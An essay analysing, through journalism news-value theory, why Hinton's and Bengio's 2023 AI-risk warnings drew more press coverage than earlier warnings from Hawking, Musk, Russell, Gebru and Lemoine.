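# Why Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's warnings about AI drew so much news coverage

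## What makes a warning news

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists whose research on neural networks underlies most current artificial intelligence. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting very large numbers of internal connections. Hinton, at the University of Toronto, helped popularise the standard method for making those adjustments in a 1986 paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams. In 2012 he and two students built an image-recognition network that persuaded much of the field that the approach worked. Bengio, at the Université de Montréal, did early work on neural networks that model language. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun, and journalists often call the three the "godfathers" of AI.

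In 2023 both Hinton and Bengio said publicly that AI might endanger humanity as a whole. Such a danger is usually called an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The idea was old. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that could design better machines, and about the need for them to stay docile. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the problem in 2014, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, published another in 2019. Newspapers had also already reported versions of the warning from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Yet people who follow the subject commonly say that Hinton's and Bengio's warnings drew far more coverage than the earlier ones. That claim may be too strong, and it needs checking against whatever counts exist. If it is even roughly true, the message alone can hardly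 explain the difference, since it had changed so little.

Journalism researchers try to explain what becomes news in terms of news values, which are features of an event or statement that make journalists more likely to report it. But when Caple and Bednarek (2013) reviewed the literature in *Delving into the Discourse*, they found scholars applying the term to qualities of events, to journalists' beliefs and even to brevity and clarity of style. They recommend keeping news values separate from other influences on selection, such as deadlines, commercial pressure and whether a reporter is available.

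### Twelve factors from 1965

Most later work starts from *The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965), which examines how events abroad become news at home. It compares the world to a mass of radio stations all broadcasting at once, where somebody turning the dial stops at some signals and passes over others. From this metaphor, Galtung and Ruge derived eight factors that they expected to hold in any culture. They added four more (the last four below) that they thought important at least in the rich countries of the north-west.

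1. Frequency: the event unfolds in the time between two editions. A murder does so, a country's economic development does not.
2. Threshold: the event is large enough, or has grown sharply enough, to register.
3. Unambiguity: it has one clear meaning.
4. Meaningfulness: it comes from a familiar culture, or it matters to the audience.
5. Consonance: it fits what people predict or want.
6. Unexpectedness: among events that are familiar and fit expectations, it is rare or unforeseen.
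7. Continuity: the subject is in the news already.
8. Composition: it helps to balance the page or the bulletin.
9. Elite nations: it involves a powerful country.
10. Elite people: it involves somebody of high rank.
11. Persons: reporters can present it as the doing of named individuals.
12. Negativity: its consequences are bad.

A slowly growing risk does poorly on the first factor. Galtung and Ruge observe that newspapers overlook the construction of a dam but report its inauguration, and AI research is more like the construction. A news peg, a dated event that gives a journalist a reason to run a story now, is therefore important. On the eleventh factor, Galtung and Ruge point out that one interview is enough for a story about a person, while a story about a structure takes many interviews and much data-gathering. A reporter with a day to fill a page can talk to one worried scientist,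 but explaining how competition between companies shapes AI development takes much longer.

### Additivity, complementarity and exclusion

To relate the factors to each other, Galtung and Ruge simplified them by treating each as either present or absent. An event could then score from 0 to 12, and they proposed this total as a measure of newsworthiness. They also offered three hypotheses to accompany the score.

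Additivity holds that the higher an event's total score across the factors, the more likely it is to become news and make headlines. Complementarity holds that an event low on one factor must be high on another to become news. Exclusion holds that an event low on both of any two factors being compared stays out of the news. The Galtung-Institut's *Galtung and Ruge* (2014), a later summary, defines exclusion more broadly, as covering events that satisfy none or very few of the factors.

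If an event needed a score of 6 to become news, it could reach that score in 924 different ways. Galtung and Ruge give this variety as one reason why the public does not notice the factors. The twelve factors also form 66 pairs, each with its own complementarity hypothesis.

Galtung and Ruge tested a handful of these on 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers, covering the crises in the Congo and Cuba in the summer of 1960 and in Cyprus in the spring of 1964. One hypothesis was that the lower a person's rank, the more negative an event has to be to make the news. For nine national groups, they computed an index from −1 (all events negative) to +1 (all positive). British top leaders scored +0.39, other members of the British elite −0.20 and ordinary Britons −0.33. The full pattern appeared in six of the nine groups. The results did not clearly support or contradict a second hypothesis,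 that events in more distant nations have to be more negative. Galtung and Ruge did not test additivity, which they called "almost too simple to mention". They concluded that their article "hypothesizes rather than demonstrates" that the factors are present.

Complementarity is also easy to find in press cuttings because the selection of stories can produce it on its own. Suppose two factors occur independently, each in half of all events, and editors print anything that has at least one of them. Every printed story that lacks the first factor will then have the second, compared with only half of the printed stories that have the first. This does not count against the hypothesis, which describes this kind of selection, but it makes the pattern weak evidence for any particular factor.

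The speaker's rank matters most in making a warning about AI news. Galtung and Ruge suggest that journalists will report even the daily routine of elite people, whereas an ordinary person has to do something unexpected or bad. Only 2 of the 612 news items in their Cyprus material quoted ordinary people. If the same pattern holds for warnings about AI, an eminent scientist can make news by stating an opinion that would not be news coming from an unknown one.

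### Two tests on British newspapers

The 1965 list became a standard reference, although it was designed for foreign news and had been tested only on crises. In *What Is News?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2001) tested it on everyday British journalism using content analysis, in which researchers code a defined set of news items by fixed rules and count the results. They recorded which of the twelve factors appeared in the main story on every news page of the *Sun*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Telegraph* during March 1999, 1,276 stories in all.

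Unambiguity was the most common factor, appearing in 589 stories, followed by elite people (588), frequency (472), negativity (454), persons (417) and continuity (354). Unexpectedness appeared in only 276 stories and threshold in 173, so Harcup and O'Neill often asked what a story was doing in the paper. The stories averaged about 3.1 factors each. Galtung and Ruge's illustrative entry level of 6 would have excluded most of these page leads.

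Coding real pages also revealed faults in the categories. Reporters learn to write unambiguous openings, so a high count for unambiguity may reflect their training more than the events. The *Mail* and its rivals, for example, wrote very clearly about NATO's bombing of Serbia. The "elite people" category grouped the President of the United States with the Spice Girls, and many stories were not about an event. Harcup and O'Neill therefore dropped frequency and unambiguity, divided the elite into a "power elite" and "celebrity", and added entertainment, good news and the newspaper's own agenda. Their final list had ten values.

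Fifteen years later, Harcup and O'Neill (2016) ran the same kind of test on their own list in *What is news?* (printed in 2017). They coded 711 page leads from ten British dailies, taking one week of November 2014 for each title and spreading the weeks over the month so that no single big story could dominate. Bad news was the most common value, appearing in 442 stories (62 per cent), followed by surprise (345), entertainment (332), follow-up (221), the power elite (216), relevance (209), magnitude (165), celebrity (145), good news (137) and the newspaper's agenda (51). The average was again low, at about 3.2 of the ten values per story.

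Newspapers differed in what they led with. The power elite featured in 33 of the *Guardian*'s 73 page leads and 6 of the *Sun*'s 66, while celebrity featured in 10 of the *Guardian*'s and 25 of the *Sun*'s. A feature that helps a story get into one paper may do little for it in another, so newsworthiness is hard to capture in a single score.

After this second test, Harcup and O'Neill listed conflict, drama, exclusivity, arresting audio-visual material and "shareability" (the likelihood that people will share a story on social media) as separate news values, bringing the total to fifteen. They write that a potential story must generally satisfy "one and preferably more" of the fifteen, which is a mild form of additivity.

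### Scoring an imaginary report

Suppose an academic who is unknown outside her field writes a technical report arguing that future AI systems could escape human control, and posts it on her web page. The report does not mention that she also works part-time for a large technology company.

Now change one feature at a time. In the second version the author is a scientist whose name newspaper readers know. In the third, the unknown academic publishes on the morning of a parliamentary hearing on AI that is already in the news. In the fourth, the company has tried to stop her from publishing and she says so in public. With 1 for present and 0 for absent, a coder might score the four versions like this:

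| News value | Harcup and O'Neill's meaning, shortened | Plain report | Famous author | Dated event | Dispute with employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | The outlet has it first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad news | Death, injury, defeat, loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conflict | Arguments, splits, strikes, war | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Surprise | Unusual, or a contrast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audio-visuals | Arresting pictures, video or sound | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
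| Shareability | Likely to spread on social media | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entertainment | Soft, funny or showbusiness stories | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drama | Rescues, sieges, searches, court cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow-up | Subject already in the news | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Power elite | Powerful people, institutions, corporations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Relevance | Groups or nations the audience knows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
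| Magnitude | Many people or a large potential impact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Celebrity | People already famous | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Good news | Recoveries, breakthroughs, wins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outlet's agenda | Fits the organisation's own aims | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Additivity predicts that the plain report is the least likely to become news and the dispute the most likely, with the other two tied in between. A version with all three changes would score 6, or 7 if the author also gave the story to one newspaper first.

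Additivity predicts only which stories are more likely to be covered, not how much more likely. Each of the fifteen news values counts as 1 if a story has it and 0 if it doesn't, so all have equal weight, and the probability of coverage rises with their sum. Harcup and O'Neill doubted equal weights from the start, remarking in 2001 that certain combinations, such as a good picture together with a top celebrity, seemed almost to guarantee a place in the paper. If fame and a dispute multiply each other's effect, a famous scientist who breaks with a famous company will get more coverage than the sum implies.

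The exercise also shows gaps in the list, which has no separate entry for scientific standing. A Turing Award winner unknown to the public is neither a celebrity nor, in any ordinary sense, a member of the power elite, yet journalists may well go to him first. Such a person is an elite source, someone whose office, fame or standing in a field makes journalists turn to them before others. Studies of which AI experts journalists quote address this kind of standing more directly than the list does. The list also no longer includes frequency, so an event's date doesn't count as a news value by itself. The hearing met the list's criteria only because newspapers were already following it.

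It also isn't really possible to change one feature at a time. The dispute changed two rows because it brought the company into the story along with the argument. Fame can also affect a second row when the author helped to invent the technology. Readers expect inventors to defend what they made, so a second coder might reasonably add a point for surprise that a celebrity from outside the field would not get. Researchers have studied this kind of surprise in defection stories, in which someone criticises or breaks with their own side.

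### The stories that nobody printed

The main objection to all such lists is that researchers draw them from newspaper archives, which contain the stories editors chose but not the ones they rejected.

In the 2014 sample, 442 page leads contained bad news and 269 did not, but these counts alone can't show whether editors favoured bad news. If 30 per cent of all the stories they could have chosen were bad news, bad stories were nearly four times as likely as others to become page leads. If 80 per cent were bad news, bad stories were less than half as likely as others to be chosen. Deciding between these cases would require a record of all the candidate stories, which no one had kept.

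*International News*, an article in the *Journal of Peace Research*, made the related criticism that most attempts to test additivity and complementarity ignore data from outside the media, and that the theory as a whole may be difficult or impossible to disprove. Disproving it would be hard because almost any printed story will match something on the lists. The 1965 list includes both what people expect and what they do not, and the later lists include both bad news and good. Galtung and Ruge admitted that they could always explain away an exception by pointing to special circumstances.

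Harcup and O'Neill acknowledged in 2001 that their own method, content analysis, cannot reveal the items that news selectors rejected or never noticed. They also accepted the media scholar John Hartley's point that finding news values in a story may tell us more about how journalists covered it than about why they chose it. Hartley's example was an obscure academic dispute of the early 1980s that the British press reported at length. The reports played up personalities, conflict and grand institutions, but those features did little to explain why editors had chosen that dispute over others.

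Harcup and O'Neill reply that published pages show what editors selected, which is better evidence than anecdote and allows comparison between newspapers and over time. They say other researchers can add interviews and newsroom observation. In their later paper they also grant that luck plays a part, as when a planned story falls through and an editor revives one already rejected, and that who is choosing, and for whom, may matter as much as any quality of the story. This is a fair defence of the list as a description, but it gives much less support to additivity, which is a claim about probabilities and has to be tested on events that didn't become news as well as those that did.

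Comparing a warning that drew little notice with a similar one that drew a lot can partly make up for not seeing the stories editors turned down. Two of Hinton's warnings are unusually similar. He spoke about the dangers of AI on the American network CBS in March 2023, while he still worked for Google, and again in May after resigning. The man and the technology were the same and only weeks had passed, so his fame cannot explain any difference in coverage. Bengio, whose standing was similar, also gave warnings that year but had not resigned from a job. Hawking and Musk were famous but had not built the technology. Timnit Gebru and Blake Lemoine both lost their jobs at Google after disputes with the company, but they were less famous than Hinton.

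The remedy is partial because warnings that no journalist noticed left no coverage to study. Even the weak cases are therefore among the more successful warnings. Seven cases are also too few to separate the effects of fifteen news values, particularly when several of the values occur together. Timing also affected the scores. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI was constantly in the news, so any warning in the following year gained a point for follow-up that an identical warning in 2015 would have lacked.

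An article count cannot by itself show what caused the coverage, because part of any total is imitation. Galtung and Ruge noted that journalists find their material largely by scanning other newspapers, and that a subject already in the headlines has a lower threshold to meet to stay there. A hundred articles may therefore reflect one editor's decision and ninety-nine reactions to it. The extreme form is a media storm, a sudden, large and lasting rise in coverage across many outlets. Totals also depend on which outlets a database includes and whether it counts every reprint of an agency report. A count can show that one warning received more attention than another, but to explain why, researchers have to know who broke the story, what event it was tied to and, ideally, what the editors thought they were doing. The German researcher Joachim Friedrich Staab, whose work Caple and Bednarek summarise,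 advised combining content analysis with surveys of journalists and newsroom observation.

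## Warnings from Hawking, Musk and other well-known people, 2014 to 2019

Between 2014 and 2019, the people whose warnings about AI made headlines were mostly famous for something else. Stephen Hawking was a theoretical physicist with a best-selling book on cosmology, and Elon Musk ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Neither had done AI research. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already warned in 1960 that machines might pursue purposes their makers did not really want.

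Newspapers hardly mentioned AI in Wiener's and Good's day. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) found only 40 *New York Times* article abstracts between 1956 and 1986 that mention it, the first from 1977. For the next thirty years, they searched the full text of more than 3 million articles and paid crowd workers to label the hopes and fears in some 8,000 paragraphs about AI or robots. Three workers read each paragraph, and a label was applied if any one of them chose it. The fear of losing control of AI appeared 231 times, fewer than eight times a year. Even this may be too high, because when Fast and Horvitz checked the same rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

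The share of articles about AI that raised the fear of losing control, though, had more than tripled since the 1980s. In 2009, before Hawking or Musk took up the subject, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on a meeting at Asilomar in California, where computer scientists debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of control. A group of AI researchers could therefore make front-page news with this subject without a celebrity among them.

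### The joint article of May 2014

In May 2014, The Independent published an article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, but named only Hawking in the headline. The rest of the headline was about the article's news peg, *Transcendence*, a film then in cinemas with Johnny Depp as an AI researcher. The four argued that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last, and that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risk.

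The headline named only Hawking, although Russell was the only AI researcher of the four. The photograph was also of Hawking, while the line beneath the headline credited "a group of leading scientists". *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*, in the trade magazine Electronic Design, named all four in its text but only Hawking in its headline. All four had put their names to the same text on the same day, so neither the message nor the timing can explain why editors preferred Hawking. His fame is the obvious explanation, although editors may also have followed the order of the names.

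The blogger Eugene Wei had already quoted Hawking's essay in *We should take Skynet seriously* on 22 April, more than a week before the London newspaper ran it. In October, Klee recalled in *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* that the essay had "made waves" that spring, but this is one journalist's memory, not a measure of how far it spread.

### Musk at MIT, Hawking at the BBC

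Musk gave his best-known warning about AI in reply to an audience member's question on 24 October 2014, when he spoke for more than an hour at the centennial symposium of the aeronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Elon Musk interviewed at MIT AeroAstro Centennial event* (Payne, 2014) relays a report from the technology site Mashable that most of the questions were about space travel. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported from the event that Musk called AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He also compared AI developers to the man in horror stories who summons a demon, sure that his pentagram and holy water will control it.

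The *Washington Post* reported Musk's answer, and other outlets based their stories on the *Post*'s report. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, credited the newspaper in an item for *Time*, which *Fortune* republished the following Monday. Bednar (2014), writing for the science site redOrbit, relied on the *Post* and another technology site, and observed that the comments about AI were the part of the session that made headlines. Much of this coverage was therefore imitation, which Galtung and Ruge had described as normal newsroom practice.

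Musk had said similar things before. Scripps News, in *Elon Musk on AI*, traced the worry back to a June interview with the business channel CNBC, in which he discussed his investments in AI research. In August he tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*, a report reposted by the Oxford Martin School. Yet a later profile, excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Why Elon Musk And Other Big Thinkers Are Worried About The Threat*, says his views "first went viral" with the MIT event. If that is right, neither his fame nor his opinion explains the jump in attention, since both were much the same in August. The demon image probably does, since it came a week before Halloween and headline writers could use it without explanation.

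Musk was also less of an outsider than Hawking. Scripps News said it was hard to call the head of Tesla a technophobe, and he had put his own money into AI. At MIT he said he increasingly favoured some regulatory oversight, which the profile in ArtsJournal calls anathema to Silicon Valley. His warning was a little surprising because it went against his own side, though he gave up nothing to make it.

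Hawking gave his warning in a BBC interview on 2 December 2014. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer system, and the BBC was interviewing him about Intel's new version of it. When asked about the system, which involved a basic form of AI, he said, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." The BBC based its headline on that sentence, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He said that such a machine would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

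The story spread quickly. The Financial Express (2014) in Bangladesh ran the BBC's opening paragraphs word for word the same day, under the BBC's headline. RNZ's *AI could be a 'threat to mankind'* (2014) appeared in New Zealand at 9.56 a.m. on 3 December, still the evening of 2 December in London. The London business paper City A.M., in *Stephen Hawking*, set the quotation beside a claim from that June that a computer program had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to make human judges believe it is a person. All three outlets could run the story without their own interview or an AI specialist.

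The interview might score four points on Harcup and O'Neill's list of ten news values, for bad news, magnitude, celebrity and surprise (a man who depended on a computer to speak was warning about computers). It arguably earns a fifth, for follow-up, because Musk had spoken less than six weeks earlier. Either total is above the average that Harcup and O'Neill found for British page leads from the previous month, but not by enough to suggest that the story would be repeated on the other side of the world within a day. The values may therefore not carry equal weight.

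### The open letter of January 2015

The next warning had the support of AI researchers, few of whom had joined the earlier ones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded in 2014, drafted an open letter and circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico in early January 2015. By the time the institute published it on 12 January, more than 150 people had signed. They included Russell, his textbook co-author Peter Norvig and the founders of the AI company DeepMind, as well as Hawking and Musk, who both sat on the institute's advisory board.

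The four-paragraph letter was mild. It said that AI could bring enormous benefits and called for research on making it safe, with a twelve-page list of research topics attached. The BBC, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and *The Independent* reported it on the first day. The *Telegraph*, the Canadian broadcaster CBC, *New Scientist* and *Wired* had done so by 16 January. Five of the eight headlines referred only to groups, such as "top scientists" or "scientists and investors". The *Guardian* named Musk, CBC named Hawking and *The Independent* named both. No headline named an AI researcher, although dozens had signed the letter.

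Tegmark complained about the tone as well. Writing on Edge, a website that publishes essays by scientists, he asked readers to look at the letter and wonder how the media could, within a day, call it "apocalyptic" and a warning of a robot uprising. He wrote that fear raises advertising revenue and that many journalists seemed unable to write about AI without a picture of an armed robot. He was defending his own project, and the eight headlines are much calmer than the ones he describes, but several of the eight presented a call for research as a warning or a call for caution.

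A donation from Musk kept the subject in the news a little longer. IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0* says the Puerto Rico conference prompted him to give $10 million for research grants on AI safety.

### The books by Bostrom and Russell

Hawking and Musk had offered a few sentences each, while Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, gave the full argument for why a machine much more intelligent than people might be impossible to control. In December 2014 the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) listed the book beside Musk's and Hawking's comments as one of three things that had "the media buzzing". Some of that attention came through Musk, whose August tweet about nuclear weapons was a recommendation of the book. News reports quoted the tweet in October,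 and many newspaper readers learned of Bostrom's argument second-hand, through Musk's recommendation.

Scholarly publishing moved more slowly than the news. Brundage submitted *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, to the journal *Futures* in September 2014, and the journal put it online the following August. By then the press had covered Musk's remark about summoning a demon, Hawking's interview and the open letter.

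The AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had signed the open letter, blamed *Superintelligence* rather than the celebrities for the amount of news about long-term risks. He objected that the book's main data on when human-level AI might arrive came from surveys of researchers' opinions, and he ran his own survey, which he thought refuted it. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered him in 2016 in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They agreed that the book had influenced the news, but attributed this to its clear explanation of the problem, which they said Etzioni had not addressed at all.

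Russell's case suggests that scientific standing alone was not enough to draw coverage. He was an eminent AI researcher who had warned publicly about AI since at least 2014. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argued that engineers should stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives and instead build ones that remain uncertain about what people want. Yet lists of the leading voices tended to leave him out. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015), Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote that the media "relentlessly" focused on Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates. Rose's *When Machines Run Amok*, a 2017 *Wall Street Journal* review of Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, named Tegmark, Musk, Hawking and Bostrom as leading proponents of AI safety research.

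*Quanta Magazine* ran a long interview with Russell in April 2015 that called him an AI pioneer, and the BBC chose him to give its 2021 Reith Lectures, a prestigious annual radio series. These gave him space to explain his views, but Hawking and Musk got the headlines. He therefore probably drew less coverage than Hinton later did, though the evidence for this is headlines and lists, not article counts. Fast and Horvitz's data can't settle the question because they record which fears were expressed but not who expressed them, and they end three years before *Human Compatible* was published.

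Even a large measured gap could have several causes. Russell was known for a textbook, not for inventing the methods behind the latest systems. He had no employer to break with, and he had held his view for years, so there was no recent change of mind to report. He also published *Human Compatible* three years before ChatGPT appeared.

### The reply that they were outside their field

Critics could say that Hawking and Musk, unlike Russell, did not know the subject. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) calls such speakers "expanding experts", people with undoubted expertise in one field whose knowledge of AI is questionable. He follows their statements in the press from 2014 to 2018 and into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and finds AI experts largely absent from the debate. In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, he writes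 more bluntly that Hawking and Musk had "little to no AI programming knowledge".

The press was partly responsible for this absence. Russell co-wrote the article that made Hawking's views news in May 2014, and dozens of specialists signed the letter of January 2015. Editors put the famous outsiders in the headlines, and critics could then object that the warnings came from outsiders. Tegmark wrote that the AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference laughed hard when somebody mentioned the claim that "AI worriers don't understand how computers work". Krakovna tried to correct the impression by pointing to the blogger Scott Alexander's list of prominent AI researchers who had made strong statements about extreme risks or about a near-term leap in machine intelligence. Everyone on the list was either a full professor with many highly cited papers or a respected industry scientist.

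Journalists used objections to these warnings mainly for balance. The BBC followed Hawking's warning by saying that "others are less gloomy", but cited only Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to remain in charge of the technology for a fairly long time. But he also said that nobody could know whether a machine more intelligent than humans would help, ignore or conceivably destroy them, so he disagreed with Hawking less than the article's structure implied. In February 2015 Bloomberg asked in a headline whether Elon Musk was right about AI, and answered that researchers didn't think so. In *Apocalyptomania*, the philosopher Don Howard began a rebuttal of Musk's 2017 speech to American state governors with the words "Elon Musk is wrong". Such rebuttals kept Musk's name at the top of the story and added conflict.

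Specialists had their own reasons to play down the danger. For the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain. They said that hype could harm their research, because the public might expect or fear more than they could deliver, though many admitted to exaggerating a little to win funding. Their objection that Hawking and Musk did not understand AI may still have been correct. A reporter in 2014 could hardly judge that objection, but could easily find a researcher willing to make it. In 2023 nobody could plausibly say that Hinton or Bengio did not understand neural networks.

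### Reach and duration

The press was already covering warnings about AI in 2014, before Hinton spoke. Hawking's sentence reached readers on several continents within a day. It was still being discussed on 4 December, when Dowe (2014) wrote in *Is Stephen Hawking right?* that Hawking had revived the debate about thinking machines taking over. On Twitter, talk of AI as a threat to human existence became common only after the last quarter of 2014, when both Musk and Hawking had made their remarks.

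The press seems not to have followed the subject continuously. It returned to it only when there was a new occasion, such as a film, a symposium, a speech aid, a letter or a meeting of governors, and in between, most AI news was about other things. Across the thirty years they studied, Fast and Horvitz found two to three times as many optimistic articles about AI as pessimistic ones, and both kinds grew quickly after 2009. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen, examined eight months of reporting on AI in six British news outlets. Most articles were prompted by industry news, and industry supplied more of the sources than any other group.

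Coverage in 2023 may therefore have differed less in how many outlets reported the first statement than in how long they kept covering it. Testing this would require counting stories in the same outlets in the weeks after Hawking's interview on 2 December 2014 and the weeks after 1 May 2023, when Hinton's resignation became public. Raw totals would be biased towards 2023, because newspapers were publishing far more about AI of every kind. Hawking's interview might account for an equal or larger share of all AI news at the time.

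## Two warnings from inside Google: Timnit Gebru in 2020 and Blake Lemoine in 2022

Unlike Hawking and Musk, Timnit Gebru and Blake Lemoine both worked on AI. Both fell out publicly with Google while Hinton was still on its staff. Their cases show how much attention a break with Google could attract when the person involved was not already famous, and what reporters chose to write about.

### Gebru's paper and how she left

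Gebru grew up in Ethiopia and earned a doctorate in computer vision at Stanford. She and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini tested software that classifies faces, and found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but 0.8 per cent for white men. By 2020 she co-led Google's Ethical AI team and had co-founded Black in AI, an organisation that supports Black researchers in the field.

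That September she messaged the linguist Emily Bender to ask whether Bender had written about the ethics of large language models, according to CNN's *How one employee's exit shook Google and the AI industry*. These programs, like the one behind ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. In 2020 few people outside the field had heard of them, but Google was already using them in its search engine.

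The exchange led to a paper with several co-authors. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that language models absorb the prejudices of the text they learn from, and that much of this text comes from an unrepresentative set of people. Women and girls made up less than 15 per cent of Wikipedia's contributors, and men 67 per cent of Reddit's users, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), a reprint from the American edition. Filtering out offensive words could make matters worse, since the filters also removed words that gay people had reclaimed. The paper also questioned how much electricity the models used, and warned that readers would find meaning in fluent text that a program had merely assembled from statistical patterns.

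Gebru says the paper had passed Google's normal approval process. In an email to colleagues, which Platformer published in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, she wrote that more than 30 researchers had received the paper for comment and that public relations and policy staff had known about the project before the writing began. About a week before Thanksgiving, she was called to a meeting with about two hours' notice, where her manager's manager told her to retract the paper. Rolling Stone India describes a narrower demand, that the Google employees take their names off it.

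Gebru answered that she would remove her name if Google told her who had criticised the paper and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she told Bloomberg in an interview quoted by Fortune (2020), she would leave after a transition period. She also emailed an internal mailing list for women and their allies, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". Google replied that it could not meet her conditions and was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. It added that parts of her email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

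Google still maintains that Gebru resigned, while she maintains that Google fired her. They broadly agree on what they wrote to each other but disagree on whether an offer to leave later, if certain conditions were not met, amounted to a resignation. Her team coined the word "resignated" for what had happened, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021). The cause is also uncertain, because Gebru first publicly attributed her dismissal to the email rather than the paper. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant research. He apologised in 2021 for how the company had handled her departure.

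### A story about an employer

Gebru broke the story herself in a tweet shortly before midnight on 2 December 2020. Fortune reported it the next day, drawing on her tweets, the Bloomberg interview and messages of support from other researchers. A second Fortune (2020) report on 4 December added Dean's version. Reporters were still interviewing her two weeks later, including those from MIT Technology Review (2020) on 16 December and the American public radio network NPR on the following two days. Reporters had a new reason to cover the story in February 2021, when Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader. WIRED (2021) ran a reconstruction of Gebru's exit as the cover story of its July/August issue. Coverage therefore continued, with gaps, for more than half a year. There seems to be no published count of the articles.

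Most of this coverage was about a labour dispute and the role of race and sex in it. Platformer's headline was about the email, and the headline of NPR's 17 December report, *Google Employees Demand Company Rehire Black Scientist Who Spoke Up About Diversity* (Allyn, 2020), doesn't mention language models. When NPR interviewed Gebru the next day, in a conversation carried by the local station KETR (2020), the host summed up the risks described in the paper in a few sentences about racist speech, subtler biases and electricity, then turned to the moment when Gebru realised there was a problem with the company. WIRED published a separate article about the paper, but the article's web address also refers to the firing.

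Gebru's case closely resembles the fourth version of the imaginary report scored earlier, the one with a dispute with an employer. The extra points for that dispute suggest why editors ran the story, but not that the dispute would then take up most of the coverage. Still, few general readers would have heard of a technical paper on language models if Google had let it appear.

### Lemoine and the chatbot

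Blake Lemoine was an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In the autumn of 2021 he began testing whether LaMDA, Google's system for generating chatbots, produced discriminatory or hateful speech. After long conversations with it about religion, rights and personhood, he came to believe LaMDA was sentient, meaning it could have feelings. He made this case to Google, which told him there was no evidence for it and much against it.

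Lemoine then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered Google's unethical conduct. In early June 2022 Google put him on paid leave for breaching its confidentiality policy. He also talked to a *Washington Post* reporter, Nitasha Tiku, and let her try the chatbot. When her questions did not produce the answers he had described, he told her that LaMDA had been telling her what she wanted to hear. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) appeared on Saturday 11 June. Google dismissed him in July.

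Other outlets quickly picked up the *Post*'s story. Prater's *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (2022) followed on the Sunday, and Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022) credited the newspaper on the Monday. NPR reported it that Thursday in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), using a portrait of Lemoine taken for the *Post*. *Instead of AI sentience, let's discuss human…*, from the technology newsletter bdtechtalks, described the week as "a frenzy of articles, interviews, and other types of media coverage". *Newsweek* was still covering the story on 5 August, when Guterl's *How Blake Lemoine Stuck Up for His Friend, the Machine* (2022) recalled that it had met with fascination, scepticism and the sort of mockery aimed at people who claim to have seen a UFO. Again,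 nobody appears to have published a count of the coverage.

This coverage was about Lemoine and whether he could be right. Within two days, reporters were also writing about experts' contempt for the claim. Kahn (2022) opened *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* by saying that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. Stanford experts called the story "pure clickbait" in Delcid's *Is Google's AI sentient?*, a piece for the university's student newspaper. Lemoine made his claim easier to dismiss by saying that his opinion rested on his religious beliefs, because no scientific framework existed for deciding the matter.

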